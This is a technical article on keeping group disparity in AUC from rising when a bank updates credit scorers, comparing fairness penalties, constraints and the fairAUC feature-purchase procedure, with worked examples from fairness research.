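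Changing the weight between rounds removes the guarantee. Suppose the bank uses a weight of 10 in one round and accepts a retrained model that lowers the bias ratio by 0.01 and accuracy by 0.09. In the next round it uses a weight of 1 and accepts a model that raises accuracy by 0.09 and the bias ratio by 0.08. Under the weight used in each round, the new model is better than the current scorer. After both rounds, accuracy is back where it started, but the bias ratio is 0.07 higher. With a fixed weight, the bias ratio could not have risen without a net gain in accuracy.

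Changing the data also removes it, because the same scorer's bias ratio may differ between the end of one round and the start of the next. Davis and colleagues also followed the three original hospital models, which nobody updated for ten years, and the accuracy gap between women and men grew in all three. If a bank re-evaluates its old model on each year's applicants, the comparison within that round is fair, but the intermediate terms in the sum no longer cancel.

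If the bank keeps the evaluation data fixed and compares scorers on the same applicants every round, it will tend to pick scorers that happen to do well on those applicants. The guarantee still holds for those applicants, but not necessarily for anyone else. Ceross and Zhu avoid this in their audits by using observations that played no part in training or in any decision to update. Even these audits can be wrong by chance. In one simulated audit, which they selected to illustrate the problem, the gap appeared to have shrunk by 1.9 percentage points when it had actually grown by 2.1.

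### When the bank has to change something

All of this assumes that the bank can choose to change nothing. Suppose it must buy a feature, and the vendor has only two left. The first would give group AUCs of 0.90 and 0.84, for a bias ratio of 0.067. The second would give 0.86 and 0.81, for a ratio of 0.058. The current ratio is 0.05, so disparity rises whichever feature the bank buys, and no penalty weight can prevent it. Even an infinite weight would only make the bank choose the second feature, which raises disparity less.

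This can easily happen with an automatic procedure such as Fong and colleagues' main one, which makes a purchase when the bias ratio exceeds the tolerance. In their tests on artificial data, they set the tolerance at one in a million so that they could watch purchases continue over many rounds. The penalty they tried did not always stop disparity from rising after a purchase.

A non-increase constraint does not create good candidates either. If the bank must choose one of those two features, no choice satisfies the constraint. Unlike with a penalty, the bank finds this out before it buys anything. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* proposes that an algorithm in this position should return "No Solution Found", so that its users can keep using what they had before. The paper acknowledges that this does not suit every application, because sometimes a new decision rule is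 unavoidable. A bank could face this if a vendor stopped supplying a feature that its current scorer needs.

An algorithm that never returns a solution would never break a fairness rule. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022), which deals with the later effects of a classifier's decisions, therefore also requires that, if a fair solution exists, the chance of finding one approaches certainty as the amount of data grows. A bank can apply a simpler test by counting how many rounds end without a change to its model. If nearly all of them do, the constraint is keeping disparity down mainly by stopping the bank from improving the model.

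The modified procedure of Fong and colleagues meets the constraint even when the bank must buy a feature. The bank adds random noise to the chosen feature for the group that would otherwise have the higher AUC. If noise completely replaces the feature for that group, its AUC stays the same, while the other group gets the feature's full benefit. If the other group would then overtake it, less noise can make the two AUCs equal. In the example, the bank could buy the feature that gives AUCs of 0.90 and 0.84 and add enough noise to limit the first group's AUC to 0.88. The bias ratio would be 0.045, and both groups would still have higher AUCs than before.

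The proof assumes that the features follow normal distributions within each combination of group and outcome. The bank also has to know each applicant's group, and it deliberately makes its scores less accurate for one group. Some lenders may not legally use group membership this way, and customers in the better-served group might well object.

### What the constraint guarantees

If the bank can keep its current scorer, a non-increase constraint always leaves it at least one permitted option, because keeping that scorer does not raise the bias ratio. The constraint prevents the ratio from rising in any round, so by induction the ratio never exceeds its starting value. This argument does not depend on a penalty weight and holds for any set of candidates, but it requires the bank to measure every scorer on the same data.

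The constraint can also become stricter than the bank intended. Suppose the bank buys R and its bias ratio falls to 0.006. It must then refuse any later candidate with a higher ratio, including one with group AUCs of 0.92 and 0.89. That candidate's ratio is 0.033, well below the original 0.05, and it would serve both groups far better than R. If the bank only needs to stay at or below its starting point, a level constraint with ε = 0.05 would let it accept this candidate.

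### A weight that works for one menu

In the first example, the bank buys R at a weight of 3 and disparity falls, but the same weight can let disparity rise in the next round. Suppose the candidate with group AUCs of 0.92 and 0.89 is then available. It adds 0.1075 to accuracy and 0.026 to the bias ratio. The penalty for that increase is only 0.079, less than the accuracy gain, so the bank accepts the candidate and the bias ratio rises from 0.006 to 0.033. To reject it, the bank would have needed a weight above about 4.1.

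Whether a weight prevents disparity from rising therefore depends on the candidates. If the bank can keep its current scorer, a weight is high enough when it exceeds the ratio of accuracy gained to disparity added for every candidate that adds disparity. No finite weight is high enough for every possible set of candidates, because that ratio has no upper limit. For example, a feature that adds 0.05 to accuracy and 0.0001 to the bias ratio scores higher than buying nothing at any weight below 500. A bank that tolerates small increases can ignore that rise, unless it has promised no increase at all.

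The menu also changes because of what the bank has already bought. Fong and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, each purchase in their main procedure raises the worse-served group's AUC by at least

¼ × γ^(3/2) × β² × (1 − δ)²

for whichever available feature gives the largest value. Here γ is the distance between the group's current AUC and 1, β measures how well the feature separates positive from negative cases in that group, and δ measures how much it overlaps with the existing score. If the group's AUC rises from 0.76 to 0.89, the minimum gain from an otherwise identical feature falls by about 69%. A similar formula applies to the better-served group, with its own values. A feature that would have narrowed the gap in round 1 may therefore widen it in round 5. On the other hand, as accuracy approaches 1 there is less left to gain, so a fixed weight allows a smaller further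 rise.

Ramirez and colleagues observe that penalty weights rarely transfer from one problem to another, because their effect depends on the scale and shape of both the objective and the constraint. Even within one problem, conditions can change during learning. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) discusses an earlier method for training systems by trial and error, which limits how far each update can move the system from its previous behaviour. The theory behind that method suggests a penalty, but the method uses a hard limit because it is difficult to find a single weight that works well throughout training.

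Their own results are less discouraging for fixed weights. On seven simulated robotics tasks, where 1 is the best result and 0 is random behaviour, weights of 1, 3 and 10 gave average scores of 0.71, 0.72 and 0.69. Versions that adjusted the weight after each update scored between 0.68 and 0.74. But these scores measure how well the robots performed, so a bank cannot use them to judge whether a fixed weight would have kept each update within a limit.

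*A Retention-Centric Framework for Continual Learning with Guaranteed Model Developmental Safety* (2024) offers a closer parallel. The goal was to improve an image model's recognition of foggy scenes without reducing its accuracy on five other weather conditions. A penalty with one weight for all five preserved accuracy on only some of them, even when the weight was very high, and heavier weights sharply reduced the improvement on fog. A method that treated each condition's previous accuracy as a constraint preserved accuracy on all five and still improved recognition of fog. The bank's problem is easier in one respect because it has only one number to protect. With five, a gain on one condition can offset a loss on another in the weighted sum, which may partly explain why the penalty failed.

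## What happened when a penalty was tried over ten rounds of adding features

Fong and colleagues call their main procedure fairAUC. In it, the bank buys whichever feature most helps the group that is behind. They tested fairAUC on artificial data and on records of defendants and hospital patients. They also looked at two ways to stop the bias ratio from rising: a penalty and added noise.

### How fairAUC picks a feature

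In each round, the bank goes through five steps:

1. It scores everyone with the features it already has and computes each group's AUC.
2. It computes the bias ratio, and buys nothing unless the ratio is above a tolerance ε.
3. It notes which group has the lower AUC.
4. For every feature on sale, it estimates what that group's AUC would be with the feature added.
5. It buys the feature with the highest estimate, for everyone in both groups, and retrains the scorer.

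The group that is behind can change from round to round. The procedure treats all features as equally expensive.

Step 4 is the hard part, because the bank can't train a scorer on data it hasn't bought. It uses averages instead. Suppose that, within a group, the scores of people who repaid follow one bell curve (a normal distribution) and the scores of people who defaulted follow another. Statisticians call this the binormal assumption. If the repayers' curve has mean μ₁ and variance σ₁², and the defaulters' curve has mean μ₀ and variance σ₀², then

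AUC = Φ( (μ₁ − μ₀) ÷ √(σ₀² + σ₁²) )

where Φ(x) is the chance that a normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1 comes out below x. This is the pair-counting definition again. Take a random repayer's score and subtract a random defaulter's. The difference follows a bell curve with mean μ₁ − μ₀ and variance σ₀² + σ₁², and the AUC is the chance that it is positive.

The quantity inside the brackets measures how far apart the two curves are, so call it the separation. An AUC of 0.76 corresponds to a separation of 0.71. A feature on sale has a separation of its own, and the bank wants to know what it would get by combining the feature with its current score. Fong and colleagues use the best weighted sum of the two, known as Fisher's linear discriminant. Its AUC is

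AUC = Φ( √( Δᵀ(Σ₀ + Σ₁)⁻¹Δ ) )

Δ contains the difference between repayers' and defaulters' mean scores and the difference between their means on the feature. Σ₀ and Σ₁ are the covariance matrices for defaulters and repayers, which describe how much the score and the feature each vary and how much they vary together.

If the variances and the correlation are the same for repayers and defaulters, the formula for the square of the combined separation simplifies to (u² + v² − 2ruv) ÷ (1 − r²), where u is the score's separation, v is the feature's and r is the correlation between them. For a group with an AUC of 0.76, adding a feature with a separation of 0.5 that has no correlation with the score gives a combined separation of 0.87 and raises the AUC to 0.81. With a correlation of 0.5, the AUC rises only to 0.77, because the score already contains much of the feature's information.

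The vendor therefore doesn't have to hand over the features before the sale, only a few means, variances and covariances for each one. The bank has to give the vendor its scores and its customers' outcomes, and the vendor must know which group each customer belongs to. A bank that doesn't want to share its scores can assume that every correlation is zero. In one test of this, eight of the ten purchases were the same, though their order was generally less efficient.

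Steps 4 and 5 don't account for the other group. Suppose the uncorrelated feature in the example has a separation of 0.9 in the better-served group, whose AUC is 0.80. That group's AUC rises to 0.89 while the worse-served group's rises to 0.81, and the bias ratio rises from 0.05 to 0.09. The ratio can also rise if the group that was behind ends up well ahead of the other.

### What fairAUC was up against

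Fong and colleagues compared fairAUC with three simpler rules. Under maxAUC, the bank buys the feature that most improves overall accuracy. When each group has its own scorer, overall accuracy is the average of the two group AUCs, weighted by group size. Under minBias, the bank buys the feature that leaves the smallest difference between the groups, even if the result is inaccurate. The third rule picks a feature at random, like a firm that collects whatever data is easy to get.

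They ran all four rules with a separate scorer for each group, and again with one scorer that doesn't use group membership, since some laws forbid lenders from using it. The general pattern was the same, except that maxAUC led to far more disparity with a single scorer.

### Ten rounds on artificial data

The main test used 20,000 simulated people with 50 features each. Half the features carried information about the outcome and half were noise. Group a had 70% of the people and group b 30%, and a quarter of each group were positive cases. Neither group was harder to predict, so any lasting gap had to come from the choice of features. The bank started with one feature chosen at random and added ten more. The tolerance was one in a million, so the bank practically always had to add a feature.

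Here is a fairAUC run with a logistic regression scorer, a standard model that adds up weighted features:

| Round | AUC, group a | AUC, group b | Bias ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.606 | 0.508 | 0.161 |
| 1 | 0.606 | 0.695 | 0.127 |
| 2 | 0.730 | 0.698 | 0.044 |
| 3 | 0.730 | 0.727 | 0.005 |
| 4 | 0.730 | 0.749 | 0.025 |
| 5 | 0.788 | 0.749 | 0.049 |
| 6 | 0.788 | 0.774 | 0.018 |
| 7 | 0.788 | 0.786 | 0.002 |
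| 8 | 0.788 | 0.805 | 0.021 |
| 9 | 0.821 | 0.805 | 0.019 |
| 10 | 0.821 | 0.813 | 0.010 |

Both groups end up with much higher AUCs, and the bias ratio falls from 0.161 to 0.010 overall, but the ratio rises in rounds 4, 5 and 8. Each time, the group that was behind overtakes the other and ends up further ahead than it had been behind. In round 5, for instance, the purchase raises group a's AUC from 0.730 to 0.788 and barely changes group b's. Every purchase in this run helps almost only one group, and the other's AUC never rises by more than about 0.003.

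These rises are partly due to the tiny tolerance. A bank with a tolerance of 0.01 would have stopped after round 3, before any of them happened, but its overall AUC would have been only 0.73 instead of 0.82.

Different models gave similar results. With a random forest, which averages many decision trees, the bank bought nine of the same ten features, and with a nonlinear support vector machine it bought eight. The random forest run had the largest jump in the bias ratio, from 0.006 to 0.148 in one round. The two groups started almost level, at 0.622 and 0.625, but the first purchase raised group a to 0.737 and group b only to 0.628. The next purchase brought the ratio back down to 0.007.

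Buying features in pairs made overshooting worse, because a bank that buys one feature at a time can switch to the other group sooner. On another artificial run, the first pair raised group a from 0.506 to 0.755 and group b from 0.581 to 0.631, so the bias ratio rose from 0.130 to 0.164. Averaged over the results after two, four, six, eight and ten features, the ratio was 0.059 for pairs and 0.024 for single purchases.

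Under maxAUC, group b's AUC stayed below group a's in every round, even though group b had its own scorer. This happened because maxAUC weights each group's AUC by group size. A feature that raises group a's AUC by 0.02 adds 0.014 to the weighted average, but the same gain for group b adds only 0.006. When most features help only one group, the bank therefore keeps buying features that help the larger one. However, maxAUC gave a higher overall AUC than fairAUC in each matching round.

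The minBias rule quickly brought the disparity down and kept it low, but the bank learned very little about either group. Once the two groups are nearly level, a useful feature that helps only one of them opens a gap, so the bank buys a column of random numbers instead because it opens no gap.

Fong and colleagues also tried weighted mixtures of fairAUC and maxAUC, which gave a range of compromises between low disparity and high accuracy. Each mixture combines two AUCs, one for the group that is behind and one for everybody. Neither contains the bias ratio, so these mixtures don't test a fairness penalty.

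### Defendants and hospital patients

Fong and colleagues also used real data, the COMPAS records of 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida, to predict who would commit a violent offence within two years of release. They compared defendants under 25, a third of the total, with older ones. The imaginary judge began with each defendant's gender and added ten features from the same records. Under fairAUC, the AUC for younger defendants rose and the gap narrowed, while under maxAUC the gap remained. The error bars were fairly large, so these results support the artificial ones but add little precision.

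Fong and colleagues then bought real data. The vendor matched only 1,679 of the defendants, and its information dated from 2022, although the arrests were from 2013 and 2014. A judge couldn't have used it, so they present the exercise only to show that such a purchase is practical. This time the younger defendants were the better-served group at the start. fairAUC again left much less disparity than maxAUC.

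I̶t̶ would be a mistake to read much into the exact curves here.

Defendants under 25 made up 30% of the matched group, and 10.3% of them, about 52 people, reoffended violently. With so few positive cases, an AUC of 0.70 has a margin of error of roughly ±0.08, based on a standard approximation.

The last dataset covers 45,715 hospital records of people with diabetes, and the task was to predict readmission within 30 days. Under maxAUC, the scorer became much more accurate for white patients (77% of the total) than for other patients. fairAUC reduced that gap and kept the AUC fairly high for both groups by the standards of this task. The graph of results runs only from 0.50 to 0.66, so no method predicted readmission well.

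### The penalty test

An appendix to the paper describes the penalty test in one short paragraph and two graphs. Fong and colleagues don't write out the formula, but they describe the method as fairAUC with a penalty on bias. The accuracy term should therefore be the one that fairAUC already maximises, the AUC of whichever group is behind at the start of the round. With a weight w on the penalty, each candidate's score would be

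(1 − w) × AUC of the group behind − w × bias ratio

with both quantities measured after the purchase. This is a different accuracy term from the mean group AUC in the bank's three-candidate example. The paragraph doesn't name the dataset either, though it was probably the artificial one.

They report two settings:

| Weight on AUC | Weight on bias ratio | Equivalent λ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
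| 50% | 50% | 1 | The bias ratio could still rise after a purchase |
| 33% | 67% | about 2 | The procedure essentially became minBias |

The graphs label the rounds from 1 to 10, but the paper gives no figures for how often the ratio rose or by how much. It also doesn't state that the ratio never rose with the heavier weight. Even minBias can't guarantee that the ratio won't rise when the bank has to buy something in every round.

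The run without a penalty, in the table of ten rounds above, helps to explain both results. Here are the three purchases that raised the bias ratio, with the change in the penalised score (AUC − λ × bias ratio) that each would have brought:

| Round | Gain in AUC for the group behind | Rise in bias ratio | Change in score, λ = 1 | Change in score, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0220 | 0.0204 | +0.0016 | −0.0188 |
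| 5 | 0.0578 | 0.0239 | +0.0339 | +0.0100 |
| 8 | 0.0187 | 0.0186 | +0.0001 | −0.0185 |

With equal weights, all three purchases score better than keeping the current scorer, though round 8 only barely does. With the heavier penalty, the purchases in rounds 4 and 8 score worse than a feature of pure noise, which would leave both AUCs and the score unchanged. Half the features on sale were pure noise, so a bank with this penalty would have had good reason to buy useless data whenever the groups were nearly level, much as it does under minBias. Disparity can still rise at λ = 2 if the group behind gains enough, as in round 5.

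This recalculation can't replace the actual test, because a bank with a penalty might have bought different features from the first round on and then faced different gaps.

The earlier bound on the total rise in disparity doesn't apply to this test because the bank could not keep its current scorer and because the accuracy term uses the AUC of whichever group is behind, so it switches groups when the lead changes. In round 5, the score includes group a's large gain. By round 6, group b is behind, so the score uses group b's AUC instead and no longer includes the gain that justified the rise in disparity.

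### Blurring the new feature

The other method, noisy fairAUC, is the one that adds noise for the group that would otherwise end up ahead. For that group, the bank replaces the new feature Z with

sZ + (1 − s)N

where N is a random number drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and s is between 0 and 1. At s = 1, the group gets the feature as sold. At s = 0, it gets only noise. The other group always gets the real feature.

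Fong and colleagues prove that some value of s keeps the bias ratio from rising without lowering either group's AUC from its value before the round. Let a₀ and b₀ be the AUCs of groups a and b before the round, and a₁ and b₁ their AUCs with the full feature. If a₁ and b₁ are equal, the bias ratio is already zero, so assume that a₁ is higher.

As s goes from 0 to 1, group a's AUC changes continuously from a₀ to a₁, because the means and covariances in the AUC formula change smoothly with s and the matrix in the formula always has an inverse. Group b's AUC stays at b₁.

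If b₁ is at least a₀, then b₁ lies between a₀ and a₁. Group a's AUC moves continuously from a₀ to a₁ as s changes, so some s gives group a an AUC of exactly b₁. The bias ratio is then zero, group a's AUC is no lower than a₀, and group b's AUC has not fallen either.

If b₁ is below a₀, the bank can set s = 0. Group a stays at a₀ and group b moves up from b₀ to b₁, or at worst stays put. The bias ratio goes from 1 − b₀/a₀ to 1 − b₁/a₀, which cannot be higher. (The paper's proof section prints the ratio with a maximum where its own definition has a minimum. The argument needs the definition.)

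Round 5 of the artificial run is an example of the first case. Enough noise would hold group a at 0.749, level with group b, instead of letting it reach 0.788. The bank needn't go that far if it only wants to keep the bias ratio from rising. By a corollary of the theorem, it can choose any ratio between the lowest one the proof guarantees and the one it would get with no noise. To keep the ratio at its previous 0.025, it could let group a reach about 0.769.

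### Who pays for the noise

The objection that the bank deliberately makes its scores less accurate for one group is stronger in round 5, because group a was the one behind. The bank would buy a feature because it helps group a, and then blur it for group a. The same would be true for group b in rounds 4 and 8, since all three rises in disparity came from overshooting. People with identical files in the group whose data is blurred could also get different scores, because each person draws a random number.

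Fong and colleagues reply that no group ends up worse off than it was before the round. The group with the noise just improves by less, and they prove a minimum for how much it still improves. Without noise, their theory guarantees each group a certain minimum gain. With noise, the guaranteed gain is at least

1 ÷ (1 + 2(1 − s)² ÷ (αs²))

of that amount, where α is a lower limit on the sum of the feature's variances among positive and negative cases. If both variances are 1, the group keeps at least 94% of the guaranteed gain at s = 0.8 and half of it at s = 0.5. They also show that blurring the feature for both groups has no advantage. Any bias ratio that the bank could reach that way, up to the one it would get with no noise, it can also reach by blurring the feature for one group, with AUCs at least as high for both.

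The comparisons so far are between the new scorer and the old one. Someone in the blurred group may prefer to compare the new scorer with the one the bank could have had by using plain fairAUC. Fong and colleagues concede that plain fairAUC gives both groups AUCs at least as high as the noisy version does. They leave managers to decide how much they value a bias ratio that never rises.

Besides the bell curves, the proof assumes that the bank knows the means and covariances exactly and that each group has its own scorer, the best possible weighted sum of the features. Under those conditions, a new feature can't hurt a group, because the group's scorer could give it a weight of zero. If everybody shares one scorer, the larger group may shift the weights in a way that makes the ranking worse for the smaller one. Small losses can occur even with separate scorers, as in the random forest run,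 where one purchase took group a from 0.819 to 0.814. Noisy fairAUC was not among the four methods in the experiments, so the case for it rests on the theorem.

### How far one test goes

The test shows that a penalty with equal weights may not stop disparity from growing. A larger experiment could not reverse that finding, because one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that such a penalty always works. The test doesn't show how often a penalty fails, since it tried only two weights, probably on one artificial dataset. A weight between those two might have avoided any rise in disparity without reducing the procedure to minBias.

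The design also made failure likely. The bank had to buy a feature in every round, and in the published runs most useful features helped mainly one group, so overshooting was hard to avoid. The procedure was also greedy, choosing the best purchase for the current round without planning ahead. A bank that applied its penalty to pairs of features could have bought one for each group and kept the groups closer together, but the paper doesn't report testing this.

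Researchers have had little chance to scrutinise the penalty test through the usual channels. Its entry in the 2022 conference proceedings is one page long, and Fong's CV from June 2026 still lists the full paper as a working paper (Fong, 2026).

The findings also cover only the bias ratio, which leaves out comparisons between groups. Yang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Minimax AUC Fairness* that within-group or between-group AUCs alone are not enough to remove unfairness.

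Finally, the artificial data came with correct group labels, which a real lender may not have. *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (2025) tested the effect of wrong labels by flipping up to half of the group labels in the training data. With Yang's method, one of the methods it tested, the largest gap between any group-level AUC and the overall AUC grew significantly as more labels were flipped in the Adult dataset of personal and income records. Noisy fairAUC depends on group labels twice, first to work out which group would end up ahead and then to decide whose data to blur.

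## Choosing the weight, and what happens as it grows

Fong and colleagues tried only two penalty weights, and the heavier one made their procedure essentially the same as minBias. A bank could try many more, but it first needs to know what raising the weight can achieve and when it stops helping.

### More weight never means more disparity, in theory

Suppose the bank has a fixed list of scorers and always finds the one with the highest penalised score. At a weight of λ₁ it chooses scorer 1, and at a higher weight of λ₂ it chooses scorer 2. Each choice must do at least as well as the other at its own weight:

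A₁ − λ₁D₁ ≥ A₂ − λ₁D₂

A₂ − λ₂D₂ ≥ A₁ − λ₂D₁

Adding the two lines cancels the accuracies and leaves (λ₂ − λ₁)(D₁ − D₂) ≥ 0. Since λ₂ is the higher weight, D₂ cannot exceed D₁. By the first line, A₂ then cannot exceed A₁, so a higher weight never increases accuracy.

Disparity can still grow from round to round, because the proof compares two weights applied to the same options, and a new round brings new options. Disparity also may not fall gradually as the weight increases. In the three-candidate example, the bank's choice jumped straight from P to R.

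Raising the weight can fail to reduce disparity when developers penalise one quantity and measure another. In *Policy-Gradient Training of Fair and Unbiased Ranking Functions*, Yadav, Du and Joachims (2021) trained ranking systems on simulated clicks. For comparison, they tested an earlier method by Singh and Joachims, which penalises disparity separately for each search, but they measured disparity across all searches. As they raised the weight, that method's rankings became less useful and the measured disparity increased. They suspect this happened partly because of the mismatch and partly because the clicks were biased, since people mostly click on what they see first.

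In one medical study, putting more weight on fairness oddly led to a model with a larger gap between groups. *Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease* (Nakamoto, Chen and colleagues, 2026) predicted which of 67,901 patients would develop kidney failure. It measured how far the true-positive rates for Black, Asian and Hispanic non-white patients fell below the rate for white patients. When models were judged by the worst-served group, a fairness weight of 0.1 led to a model whose largest gap was 4 percentage points, while weights of 0.4 and above led to one whose largest gap was 6 points.

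The proof rules out a rise in the quantity being optimised, so the published gaps must differ from that quantity in some way. The models were compared on patients left out of the fitting, and only about 100 of the Asian patients developed kidney failure, so the estimates for that group were probably noisy.

### When the weight is enormous

Dividing the penalised score by λ gives A/λ − D, which ranks the scorers in the same order. As λ grows, A/λ shrinks towards zero, so the bank ends up choosing the scorer with the least disparity and using accuracy only to break ties. With a short list of scorers, this happens at a finite weight. If every accuracy lies between 0.5 and 1, and the lowest disparity is 0.01 below the next lowest, any weight above 50 is enough.

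The scorer with the least disparity may be useless. If the bank gives every applicant a score of 50, every pair is tied. A tie counts as half a correct pair, so the AUC is 0.5 in both groups and the bias ratio is 0. A scorer with group AUCs of 0.900 and 0.899 has a bias ratio of about 0.001, so at any weight above about 360 the constant scorer does better on the penalized objective.

The same thing can happen less obviously at weights more reasonable than 360, as when minBias led the bank to buy columns of random numbers. In *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026) found it when they combined ready-made classifiers to minimise a weighted sum of prediction error and the gap between groups' rates of positive predictions. On the COMPAS data, the combination with the smallest gap gave everyone the same prediction, and that prediction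 varied from one run to the next.

Constraints can have this problem too. Taturyan and colleagues also tried a method with a constraint, and its accuracy collapsed on a dataset of personal incomes when the limit was tight. The likely reason is that none of the ordinary classifiers had a gap close to zero, so the method could meet the limit only by mixing in classifiers that give everyone the same answer. Adding 20 classifiers trained on data with deliberately flipped labels prevented the collapse by giving the method other ways to close the gap. A bank whose penalised model has become useless might therefore look for better candidate classifiers before lowering the weight.

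### The most profitable policy with exact parity

A more encouraging account of the limit comes from Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*. In their model, a bank chooses what share of each group to lend to and pays a penalty for any difference between the two shares. With a weight of zero, the bank simply maximises its profit. As the weight goes to infinity, its policy approaches the most profitable one that lends to both groups at exactly the same rate. (Whether equal lending rates help borrowers later on is a separate matter, and Liu and colleagues found that they can do harm.)

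This agrees with the earlier description whenever exact parity is attainable. The lowest possible disparity is then zero, so the tied policies are those with exact parity, and breaking the tie by profit selects the most profitable one. Lending to nobody also gives exact parity, but it is less profitable than, for example, a policy that lends to 30% of each group and makes a profit.

The bank in Liu and colleagues' model can set each group's lending rate freely, so many policies give it exact parity. A bank that picks one feature from a vendor's list has much less freedom. Two groups' AUCs will rarely be exactly equal, so the constant scorer may be the only option with a bias ratio of zero. If so, a constraint that requires a ratio of zero would make the bank choose the constant scorer too. If the list has no such scorer, the constraint has no solution, while the penalty still leads the bank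 to the option with the least disparity.

### The shape of the penalty

So far the penalty has been λ times disparity. Some developers square the disparity first, which changes the penalty's effect at both small and large weights. Montaseri and Gohari (2024), in *Impact of Fairness Regulations on Institutions' Policies and Population Qualifications*, worked out how the effects differ for an institution that selects people, such as an employer or a university.

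Each person has a value to the institution, positive or negative. Without a penalty, the institution selects everyone with a positive value, and one group may end up with a higher selection rate than the other. To narrow the gap by one percentage point, it has to change its decision for 1% of one group. It can reject people of positive value in the group that is ahead, or accept people of negative value in the group that is behind. The cost per unit of gap is therefore

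group's share of the population × value lost per person

and the institution starts with the people for whom this is lowest. If the penalty saves it less than that, nothing changes.

One of their examples has two groups of equal size, in which people are worth +2, −1 or −2 to the institution. In group A, 60% are worth +2, compared with 40% in group B, and 10% of each group are worth −1. Without a penalty, the gap is therefore 20 percentage points. The institution can narrow it with the least loss by accepting the people in group B who are worth −1, which halves the gap and loses ½ × 1 = 0.5 per unit of gap closed. Narrowing it further loses ½ × 2 = 1 per unit. With an ordinary penalty, the institution therefore changes whom it accepts at weights of 0.5 and 1.

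A squared penalty saves the institution 2λ × gap per unit, which becomes smaller as the gap closes. Applying this to the same example gives the last column of the table:

| Weight λ | Gap, penalty λ × gap | Gap, penalty λ × gap² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.005 |

The squared penalty never closes the gap completely, however heavy the weight. Montaseri and Gohari prove this in general for their model. The slope of a squared penalty is zero when the gap is zero, so closing the last bit of the gap barely reduces the penalty, while the institution still has to give something up to do it. A gap of half a percentage point may be acceptable, though, and the squared penalty can reach gaps, such as 0.125, that the ordinary penalty skips.

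The squared penalty has a more serious weakness for someone who wants to stop disparity from growing. It is weakest when the groups are almost level, so a small gap can start to grow again while adding very little to the penalty. The weight at which the penalty starts to have any effect is the smallest loss per unit of gap closed, divided by twice the current gap. In the example, that is 0.5/0.4 = 1.25. With a gap of 0.01 and the same smallest loss, it would be 25. The bank's own penalty, λ times the bias ratio, doesn't weaken in this way.

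Montaseri and Gohari also tested their results on the records of 20,649 American law students, treating admission as the decision. They set a student's value to the grade average minus 2.95, so that averages of 3.0 and above counted as positive, and compared white with non-white students. Their figures for the two groups, 17,921 and 3,485, add up to more than 20,649. Small weights had no effect on the gap in admission rates under a linear, squared or exponential penalty. Large enough weights closed the gap under the linear and exponential penalties but not the squared one. The linear penalty produced equal admission rates at a weight of 0.05 but not at 0.03.

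The formula helps to explain those numbers. Non-white students made up about 16% of the total, and an average of 2.9 is 0.05 below the cut-off. Admitting non-white students with that average loses about 0.16 × 0.05 = 0.008 in grades for each unit by which the gap narrows, so a linear penalty should start to have an effect at a weight of about 0.008. A weight of 0.03 is enough to admit those with an average of 2.8, but not 2.7. A weight of 0.05 would have no effect in the example with values of +2, −1 and −2, because those values are much larger than these differences in grades.

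### Penalties that overshoot

A penalty can also reverse a gap. Nakamoto and colleagues penalise the true-positive rate for white patients minus the rate for another group, without taking the absolute value, so once the other group has caught up, putting it further ahead still lowers the penalised total. At extremely large weights, that total is lowest when the model gives every white patient a 0% chance of kidney failure and everyone in the other groups a 100% chance. Their model doesn't use race to make predictions, so it couldn't do this exactly, but it could move in that direction through features related to race.

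They choose the weights with a separate score, which counts a negative gap as zero. The score would therefore miss a modest overshoot past zero, but it also includes accuracy, which should rule out extreme ones. Counting only positive gaps is arguably reasonable here, because missing a patient who will develop kidney failure does more harm than a false alarm, and the groups they studied already have higher rates of the disease than white patients. A bank that objects to gaps in either direction should penalise the absolute difference, or use the ratio of the lower figure to the higher one.

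The method worked well at moderate weights. One set of weights cut the average gap from 7 percentage points to 1 and left accuracy at 95%, although Asian patients still had a gap of 10 points. The constrained methods in the comparison either identified at most 14% of the patients who later developed kidney failure or had an accuracy of only 40%. The comparison may somewhat favor the penalty, because the researchers tuned their own method and left most settings of the others at their defaults.

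### Searching for a weight

How much work is it to find a weight that gives a particular result? Ramirez and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 400 artificial points, half of them in class 0 and half in class 1. They required the average predicted probability of class 0 to be at least 70%. This is a quota and not a gap between groups, but the search for a weight is similar. They tried 20 weights between 0 and 100:

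| Weight | Average probability of class 0 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.46 or less | 50–51% | 99.75% |
| 1 | 54% | 99.5% |
| 2.15 | 75% | 74% |
| 4.6 | 89% | 50% |
| 10 to 100 | 95–99.5% | 50% |

None of them reached the target. At weights of 4.6 and above, the classifier is about as accurate as one that puts everyone in class 0, so the penalty has produced nearly the same result as the constant scorer.

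They then used a method that adjusts the weight during training, raising it when the average is below 70% and lowering it when the average is above. The developer chooses only a step size, which controls how fast the weight changes. When they used the same 20 numbers as step sizes, 15 runs ended at 70%, with an accuracy of 84%. The other five had the smallest step sizes, so the weight rose too slowly or not at all. The best fixed weight, 2.15, also met the requirement, but with an accuracy of 74%.

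The test is slightly unfair to fixed weights, because a developer who saw 54% at a weight of 1 and 75% at 2.15 would try something in between. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search might well succeed. Nearly all the successful runs finished with a weight of 1.83, which would have been a good value to try, but the developer could not know this beforehand, and nearby weights give very different classifiers.

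Bisection is a more systematic search. The developer starts with one weight that is too low and one that is too high, then repeatedly narrows the range by trying a weight in between. This relies on the rule that a heavier weight never increases the penalised quantity. Ramirez and colleagues used bisection to train an image classifier with at most 50% of its connections active. A weight of 0.001 left 84.5% active, and a weight of 1 left 25.3%. The next five runs left 68.1%, 54.2%, 39.0%, 46.9% and 50.5%, the last of which was within their tolerance of one percentage point.

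The seven runs took about eight minutes each, or nearly an hour in total. For a model that takes a week to train, the same search would take seven weeks. A single run with a constraint took only about 2% longer than one of the seven runs.

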